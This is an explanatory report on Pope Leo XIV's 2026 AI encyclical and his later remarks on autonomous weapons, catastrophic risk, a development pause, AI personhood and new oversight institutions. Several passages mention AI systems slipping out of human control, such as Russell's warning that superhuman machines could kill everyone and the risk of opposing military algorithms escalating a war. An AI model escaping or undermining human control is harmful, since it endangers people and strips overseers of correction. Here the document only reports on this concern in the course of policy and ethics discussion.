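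Paragraph 108 treats data as a common good, applying the principle of the universal destination of goods. Abbott (2026), a former general counsel of the US Federal Trade Commission, warns in the commentary *Markets, AI, and Human Flourishing* that public control over data can also lead to surveillance and political favouritism. If a government held everyone's medical records in common, its police would be tempted to use them. Leo's principle therefore needs privacy rules at least as strong as the existing ones, which companies evade.

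In paragraph 110, Leo calls for AI to be "disarmed", a phrase that made headlines. He means that people should free it from the race for military, commercial and cognitive dominance. In his address at the launch, printed in *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he said he had deliberately chosen a strong word to attract attention, and compared the task with nuclear disarmament. The comparison is loose because AI, unlike a warhead, has everyday uses and is hard for inspectors to count. Leo also said that AI, like nuclear energy, must serve everyone, so he wants to change its purposes and who controls it, not dismantle it. In paragraph 111 of the encyclical, he appeals directly to developers, whom he holds responsible for their design choices.

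### Transhumanism and work

Transhumanists hope to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, and some posthumanists expect people to merge with machines or give way to them. Leo rejects both visions in paragraphs 115–117, writing, "Finitude does not diminish us." Mowshowitz finds this ironic, since Leo promises the faithful eternal life. The Catholic reply is that eternal life is a gift from God, not something people engineer, and that learning to accept limits and depend on one another is part of growing up. That reply will satisfy only those who believe in the gift. It also leaves the practical difficulty of deciding which limits to accept, since medicine fights human limits too, and a drug that slowed dementia in the old might sharpen memory in the young.

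Leo's treatment of work (paragraphs 150–156) is closer to *Rerum Novarum*. He shares the fears expressed in *Antiqua et Nova* about lost skills and automated surveillance, and also expects AI to divide the economy between a well-paid technical class and a large group in insecure jobs or none. The remedies Abbott lists are public support for retraining, protection of employment, a say for workers in decisions about production, and company accounts that measure the quality of jobs as well as profit. The employment evidence from 2026 is mixed. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, by the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), put employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs 19 percent below that of their peers. A Statistics Canada study, which Head Topics reported in November 2026, found no broad evidence that AI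 had substantially cut hiring.

Critics object to this part for opposite reasons. Abbott argues that Leo sees the job a machine replaces but not the lower prices and new businesses that follow, and that the poor gain most from cheap tutoring, translation and diagnosis. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* (2026) argues that retraining suits small-scale unemployment and would be useless if AI companies succeed in automating most work. Both could be right at different times, since Abbott describes how earlier automation went, and retraining only helps if there are still jobs that people do better than machines.

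Häggström asks the more basic question of whether society should be organised around wage labour at all once technology could free people from it. Leo assumes that it should, because in Catholic teaching, work is part of how a person grows and takes responsibility. Leo would need to explain why raising children, studying or volunteering could not do the same for someone with a secure income.

### The presentation at the Vatican

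Leo presented the encyclical himself on 25 May 2026, in the Vatican's New Synod Hall. No pope had presented his own encyclical before, according to McLellan. Chris Olah, a 33-year-old co-founder of Anthropic and an atheist, sat on the stage with the cardinals and theologians.

In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*, Olah (2026) acknowledged that every leading AI lab, including his own, is subject to commercial and geopolitical pressures, and to pride and ambition, that "can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing". He said the labs therefore need critics who don't share those incentives. He asked the Church for help with three questions. The first was how poor countries can share in gains that arise in a few rich ones if AI displaces labour on a very large scale. He said no mechanism for this exists. The second was what it would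 mean for people and families to flourish alongside AI, and the third was what these systems are. His team studies the inside of AI models, and he reported "evidence of introspection" and internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease". He said he did not know what this meant.

Leo XIV thanked Olah and accepted his "invitation to walk together" in the name of the Church. He said that the Church had no technical answers but brought a wisdom about the human person, who has "a freedom, an interiority" that no machine can replace. He did not address Olah's findings about the inside of the models.

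In the days that followed, the heads of the largest technology companies said almost nothing, while American politicians said more. *The Grand Humbling*, an article in the firmly pro-Leo newsletter Letters from Leo, reports that Vice President JD Vance called the encyclical "very profound", while Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said he "didn't know that tech editorializing was part of the role of being Pope". Leo XIV had addressed that complaint in the encyclical, where he recalls that people told Leo XIII not to waste the Church's energy on worldly matters, and that Leo XIII answered that preachers of the Gospel cannot overlook people's concrete lives.

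### Did Anthropic borrow the pope's authority?

Matthew Walther, editor of the Catholic magazine *The Lamp*, questioned in the New York Times whether Olah belonged on the stage. According to Letters from Leo, he considers AI "unambiguously evil" and the encyclical naive for trying to manage what the Church should resist. Olah's presence is a problem even for those who don't go that far. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was heading for a stock market listing at close to a trillion dollars. Such a company gains from looking conscientious, and admitting to bad incentives beside a pope helps it look that way. UnHerd's *Pope Leo's encyclical fails to tackle the AI threat* (2026) uses the scholar Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype" for dire warnings about a technology that serve as publicity for it.

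Brian Patrick Green, who directs technology ethics at a Jesuit university's ethics centre, thought Olah was "probably the right person" in the industry to invite (Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Why is AI Company Anthropic Helping Launch Pope Leo XIV's Encyclical?*). Brendan McGuire, a parish priest in Silicon Valley, told McLellan and other reporters that the industry's leaders are worried about what they are making and have asked for partnership, and that refusing would be "morally reprehensible". Neither reply fully answers the objection, because the Church could talk to Anthropic regularly without sharing a launch with it.

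A better defence is that Olah admitted good intentions are not enough, which is useful to anyone who wants to regulate his company. Wagman (2026), in *Pope and Anthropic agree AI companies cannot govern alone*, thinks governments should take notice when an AI company and the Holy See agree on this. The Vatican could have kept that benefit and avoided most of the embarrassment by seating one of Anthropic's critics next to him.

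### Too vague, or too heavy-handed

Leo asks for transparency, independent review, legal frameworks and international rules, but leaves nearly all the detail to others. Transformer finds "no specifics" on how to spread the wealth from AI. One of its readers suggested that the head of an AI lab would much rather hear a lecture on data and water consumption than a demand that no frontier model be released without independent evaluation.

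Others fear what would happen if governments followed Leo's advice. Abbott argues that regulation may protect the companies whose power worries the pope, because large firms can afford the lawyers and auditors that complex rules require. David Sacks, who used to run White House AI policy, warned that governments would use their power over AI for surveillance. ITIF adds that subsidiarity is an odd basis for international rules.

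The last objection is the easiest to answer. No town or parish can inspect a model that a company trains in one country and sells in many, so under subsidiarity that task falls to a larger body. Pius XI, who gave the principle its classic form in 1931, worried about concentrated economic power as well as the state. Abbott's objection is harder to answer. He accuses Leo of treating government as a neutral guardian. That is not quite fair, because Leo complains that "regulatory influence" remains in the hands of a few. But if large firms already sway the regulators, more regulation will not help unless somebody first makes the regulators independent, and Leo offers no plan for that.

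### Paragraphs 98 and 99

Leo writes in paragraph 98 that nobody fully understands how AI systems work inside. In paragraph 99, he states that they "do not undergo experiences", feel no joy or pain, and "do not understand what they produce". Häggström finds the two paragraphs "in some tension", though perhaps not in full contradiction. Mowshowitz says that Leo makes these claims "mostly without argument", and quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who called the "axiomatic denial of AI cognition" a "punt of the highest order". Yuval Levin objects in *The New Atlantis* that Leo defines AI mostly by what it is not. Dan Hitchens, in *UnHerd*, sides with Leo against Olah's talk of introspection, but also finds the treatment of machine consciousness too short.

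Some of paragraph 99's claims can be confirmed without looking inside a chatbot, such as that it has no body and did not grow up in a family. The claims about experience and understanding can't be confirmed this way, and Leo supports them with two arguments that don't fit together well. One is the older Catholic argument that full understanding belongs to a being with a spiritual soul. Häggström rejects this argument but concedes that it makes the position coherent, because if people are more than their atoms, the fact that brains produce thought does not prove that computers can. On this argument, no discovery about a chatbot's inner workings could change the conclusion, so it does not matter that they are unknown.

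Leo's other argument is that machine learning is only "a form of statistical adaptation based on data and feedback". This is a claim about how the systems work, so his own warning in paragraph 98 that statements about AI quickly go out of date applies to it. It also doesn't establish that the systems lack understanding, because a process that is statistical at one level of description may amount to understanding at another.

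Olah's findings do not refute paragraph 99, because a system could have states that "functionally" mirror emotions, as he put it, and still feel nothing. But the findings do make it harder to treat the question as settled. Olah asked only that the Church continue its "discernment" about the nature of AI models, a word Leo also uses at the end of paragraph 98.

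## Leo XIV since the encyclical: weapons, catastrophic risk and new institutions

Since he presented *Magnifica Humanitas* in May 2026, Leo XIV has spoken about AI to legislators, scientists, journalists and Nobel laureates. Much of what he has said repeats the encyclical, perhaps on purpose. In *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'* (Gioino, 2026), Christopher Hale, founder of Letters from Leo, says that nobody reads a 200-page encyclical, so a pope often reveals parts of it over weeks and months. But Leo has also pressed governments to ban autonomous weapons and contradicted the American president on whether AI could get out of control.

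### War after "just war" theory

Catholic theologians have asked since Augustine when a war can be just. According to the Catechism, the Church's official summary of its teaching, a country may defend itself by force only if the damage the aggressor inflicts is lasting, grave and certain, other means have failed, the defence has a serious chance of success, and using weapons will not cause worse evils than it removes. Once fighting starts, the country must distinguish soldiers from civilians and keep its force in proportion to its aim.

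Leo calls just war theory "outdated" in paragraph 192 of the encyclical. The Trump administration had recently invoked it, according to Agence France-Presse's *No AI algorithm can make war morally acceptable, says Pope Leo* (2026), and Leo had clashed with the White House over the war in Iran. He probably means that governments treat the theory as permission to go to war, and that modern weapons make its conditions very hard to meet. Francis had made the second point in his 2020 encyclical *Fratelli Tutti*. Leo is unlikely to mean that every war is wrong, since that would contradict the Catechism on self-defence and make his request for new, "rigorous" constraints on the use of force pointless.

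Cardinal Michael Czerny told an audience in Sofia in November that Leo considers just war theory superseded. But a Holy See paper on autonomous weapons from the same week does not enter that debate or question armed defence, as InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026) points out. The paper even relies on distinction and proportionality, which the just war tradition helped to develop, so these rules on how to fight remain in use whatever happens to the tradition's rules on when war is justified.

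Leo's central demand on military AI is that people keep control of decisions about life and the use of force. He has since summarised paragraphs 198–200 as requiring human oversight that is "effective, informed and responsible". This most naturally means that a person must still be able to stop the attack, know enough about the target to judge it, and answer for the result.

That standard applies to more than autonomous weapons. The Israeli magazine +972 reported in 2024 that officers in Gaza often spent about 20 seconds on each target marked by a program called Lavender. The Israeli army disputed the report and described the program as a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the report is right, Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, because officers approved every strike, but their oversight was hardly informed.

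Leo repeated this demand in August, when he warned the International Institute of Administrative Sciences against entrusting decisions about life to machines, according to Catholic Culture's *Pope applauds institute's attention to AI*. He did so again in October. By the test of repetition in *Lumen Gentium*, this is among his firmest teachings on AI.

### What the Holy See asked for in Geneva

On 30 October Leo encouraged the states due to meet in Geneva the next month to take "concrete steps toward banning lethal autonomous weapons". They were to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty from the early 1980s that restricts land mines and similar arms. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, had appealed to the same states in August, warning that the world was close to crossing a "moral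 red line", the autonomous targeting of humans by machines (Silverman (2026), in *Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks*).

In a position paper dated 19 November, the day before the conference was due to end, the Holy See asked for a legally binding agreement and a moratorium in the meantime. Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems* quotes the paper's proposal to prohibit weapons that target people, as well as any whose use "can be expected to cause accidental human casualties". States would regulate the rest.

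This is narrower than a ban on all autonomous weapons, and close to what the Red Cross has recommended since 2021. It seems to allow systems that shoot down incoming missiles. But the clause about accidental casualties is very broad. Debris from an intercepted missile can kill a passer-by, and a strict reader could expect almost any explosive weapon to cause an accident eventually.

The paper's main argument is moral. According to Catholic World Report's *Holy See to UN weapons conference* (2026), machines "can make only calculations", while moral judgement involves conscience, responsibility and recognising others as people. The Holy See adds that AI makes war faster and more impersonal and separates decision-makers from the suffering war causes. It also thinks that how armies fight affects whether their countries can make peace afterwards.

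The Holy See also makes a more practical argument that doesn't depend on a theory of conscience. It warns that the algorithms of opposing sides could interact in unforeseen ways and escalate a conflict faster than anyone could control. Something similar but milder happened to stock markets in the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped to drive American share prices down and up again within minutes. Exchanges can halt trading and cancel the worst trades, but armies can't undo an attack.

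### The military case for autonomy

Supporters of autonomous weapons also argue that they could protect civilians. In a 2018 working paper for the Geneva talks, the United States argued that autonomy could reduce harm to civilians, for example through munitions that identify targets more accurately or disable themselves when they miss. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but not necessarily a human decision on every attack. Russia has long maintained that existing humanitarian law is enough.

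Armed forces have two further reasons to let weapons act without human approval. A ship's crew facing a dozen missiles has no time to approve each shot. If the enemy jams a drone's radio link, the drone must either finish its mission alone or fail, which matters a great deal in Ukraine, where both sides jam constantly. A government that gave up such drones would also have to trust its enemies to do the same.

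The Holy See's proposal could allow the ship's guns, because they shoot at missiles. But the Holy See specifically wants to prohibit drones that attack infantry after losing contact with their operators, and these are the weapons that an army short of soldiers most wants to have.

The argument from conscience also doesn't answer the American claim about accuracy. If an autonomous system killed half as many civilians as a human crew would, the Holy See would be asking states to accept more civilian deaths so that a person makes each decision. It could reply that a killing nobody decided on is wrong in itself, as Francis implied at the G7, but a general choosing between the two systems may not be persuaded. The escalation argument is more likely to persuade generals, because they don't want to lose control of a war either.

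### What governments agreed

Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so any one of the three could block a treaty.

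Early on 21 November, the delegates agreed on a compromise that gives countries two years to suggest rules, which could be legally binding or optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called the result a "significant achievement" but admitted that it might fall short. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, complained that states had only agreed to talk "for the 14th year".

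The Holy See got neither its moratorium nor a promise of a treaty. As a party to the convention, it can block consensus, but that helps only those who would be content with no agreement. States can also negotiate a treaty outside the consensus system. In 2007 and 2008, the Holy See was in the small group of states that led such negotiations for a treaty against cluster bombs. The group also included Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand, which were all among the seven countries that wanted negotiations this time. A treaty made this way could be strict, but the United States, Russia and Israel never joined the one on cluster bombs.

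### "Fake news" and catastrophic risk

On 28 September 2026, on the flight home from France, a journalist asked Leo what the United States and China in particular should do to prevent AI from posing catastrophic risks to humanity. President Trump had called concerns about AI going rogue a "hoax" and efforts to limit the technology part of a "conspiracy" by his political opponents. He often warns that the United States must stay ahead of China.

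Without naming Trump, Leo replied that people should take seriously the concerns of many AI specialists, and that he did not think these were "fake news", as some had claimed (AsiaOne's *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* (2026)). "We can't just sit back and pretend nothing is going to happen," he said. But he told the journalists that he was not in "panic mode" and sleeps at night. He wanted to find ways to keep AI from ever destroying humanity or "removing humanity from the conversation", and was "relatively optimistic" that this was possible.

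This claim is modest, since Leo did not estimate how likely a catastrophe is or explain how one might happen. He deferred to experts, which is reasonable for a pope, though experts disagree. Remarks to journalists on a plane also carry very little formal authority.

Leo did not really answer the question about the United States and China either. He proposed inviting political leaders, AI companies and social organisations to look together at what is happening and what may come. Trump's supporters could reply that a country that slows down while its rival does not will lose. In October, Leo responded that people who treat AI as a race look only at the finish line and forget those left behind. This is a moral objection to racing, and it leaves open how a government could stop safely. Trump and Xi Jinping had taken a small practical step the week before the flight by agreeing to explore a system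 for notifying each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

### A slower pace, not a pause

Leo has endorsed slower AI development, but he has not called for a pause. In a pause, companies would stop training more capable models until they met some condition, such as showing that they could control them. Paragraph 106 of the encyclical asks for a slower pace, with more time for testing and public debate. Wysocki (2026), in *What Pope Leo has said about an 'A.I. pause'*, credits Leo with talking about a pause long before the alarm of September, but "pause" is stronger than the encyclical's wording. The moratorium that the Holy See requested in Geneva applies only to weapons.

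The Future of Life Institute has asked for much more. In 2023 it published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and in 2025 a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. Paolo Benanti, the friar who helped create the Rome Call, signed the 2025 statement. Leo included neither demand in his five considerations when he addressed a meeting that the institute had co-organised.

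He may have good reasons for this, since whether a pause would work depends on what rival companies and governments would do, and Catholics may disagree with a pope about that kind of practical judgement. But "slower" is not a standard anyone can check, and a company that delayed a model by a week could say it had done what the pope asked.

### The meeting of 30 October

The Pontifical Academy for Life and the Future of Life Institute held the meeting at the Vatican on 30 October. The guests included Tegmark, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and Valérie Pisano, who heads the Quebec research institute Mila. Russell said that the leading developers are trying to build superhuman machines, and that they admit success would bring "a good chance that every human being will die". He wanted them to build systems guaranteed to stay under control instead.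 Tegmark thought the Vatican could help steer AI onto a better path through "strong moral leadership" (Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican's 'strong moral leadership' on AI*).

In *Report from the Vatican*, Marcus (2026) calls Leo "by far the clearest thinker on AI among prominent world leaders" and endorses all five of his considerations. He told the meeting that he agreed with Russell that the current path is "untenable", and with Pisano that people mistake it for the only one. Marcus is best known for arguing that today's systems are unreliable, while Russell worries more about what very capable ones would do. Both can accept Leo's statement that a reliable system is worth more than an exceptionally powerful one whose consequences nobody can foresee or control. The audience was sympathetic, though, and Leo remarked that his guests seemed to share a certain unease about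 how AI is developing.

Leo offered five considerations. The first was that the future of AI is not predetermined, and he said that people have a responsibility to guide AI, to change it and, when necessary, to reject some of its applications. The second was that machines are tools and not persons, and the third was that people must never delegate certain decisions. The fourth was that technology must serve the common good, and he asked that the benefits reach those most in need. The fifth was that the world needs institutions able to apply the ethical principles it already knows.

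The translations differ on the third. In English, Leo warns that a person on a "target list" or in a border control database may become a mere data point. The Italian text, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (Leo XIV, 2026), refers instead to a list of suspects, which sounds more like police work than war. His rule covers both, since it applies to decisions about freedom as well as life and force.

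### Legal personhood for AI

Leo also rejected proposals to give AI systems rights or legal personhood. He quoted paragraph 99 of the encyclical, which denies that such systems have experiences. He also argued that personhood could obscure human responsibility and leave people who suffer harm to confront "a faceless entity".

Legal persons need not be human. A company is one, so it can own property, sign contracts and be sued. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. If a lender's AI agent were the responsible party when it wrongly cancelled a family's mortgage, the family might have to sue a program with no money, while the lender that deployed it and the developer that trained it avoided liability.

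This argument is stronger than the one from paragraph 99, because it works even for someone who thinks that machines may have feelings. But it is narrower, because it counts only against making an AI system liable in place of people, and lawmakers could meet even that concern by keeping the owners liable as well or requiring insurance. The law could still protect AI systems from cruelty if they turned out to be able to suffer, just as many countries protect animals without holding them liable for harm. To reject that kind of right, Leo still needs the claim that machines feel nothing.

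### Institutions

Leo called the lack of institutions "perhaps the most urgent" challenge. He wants shared standards, independent oversight and clear accountability, so that people can examine and challenge decisions about AI and obtain a remedy for harm. The Associated Press's *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race* (2026) presented this as the main news of the address.

The Holy See's most specific proposal is an International Organisation for Artificial Intelligence, which would supervise the development of autonomous weapons. Vatican diplomats first suggested it in 2021, and the Geneva paper revives the idea, according to InfoVaticana. Inspection would be its hardest task, because a software update could let a remote-controlled drone choose its own targets after it had been inspected. The organisation would need to see code and test records, which armies guard closely.

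The Vatican's own new body, the Inter-Dicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence, is much less ambitious. It dates from May 2026 and brings together several departments of the Holy See. Leo told journalists on the September flight that its first purpose was to coordinate how Vatican City uses AI and to study the risks and benefits (OSV News' *Pope Leo says AI concerns are real* (2026)). After the encyclical, people from many fields contacted the Vatican, and the work widened to dialogue and research on keeping AI from destroying humanity. Commission members attended the October meeting, where Marcus heard Tegmark recommend what the commission might put forward, so it was apparently still collecting ideas. It may advise the pope well, but it has no power over any company.

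National parliaments do have such power. On 21 August Leo told the International Catholic Legislators Network that their task was "not to hinder innovation but to guide it wisely". He asked for laws that protect users from exploitation, preserve privacy and require transparency, with oversight at local, national and international level, but left the drafting to the legislators (Leo XIV, 2026, *Address of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV to Participants in the Meeting*). He warned that poor countries could come to depend on rich ones for AI, and that the technology could be a vehicle for "ideological or economic colonialism". He also asked the legislators to protect families from content that "distorts desire" and from economic models that make family life precarious.

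From 14 to 16 July, the Vatican hosted more than 200 Nobel laureates, academics and innovators in the papal gardens at Castel Gandolfo for an assembly on AI and nuclear war. *Pope's encyclical sparks Vatican summit on AI, nuclear disarmament* (Adibuah, 2026) reports that the encyclical inspired the event, which was to end with a declaration at Rome's city hall. On 2 December, Leo received participants in a summit of Nobel peace laureates and urged them to continue their efforts so that AI "may become an instrument of peace" (*Pope Leo XIV urges Nobel laureates*, Catholic Standard).
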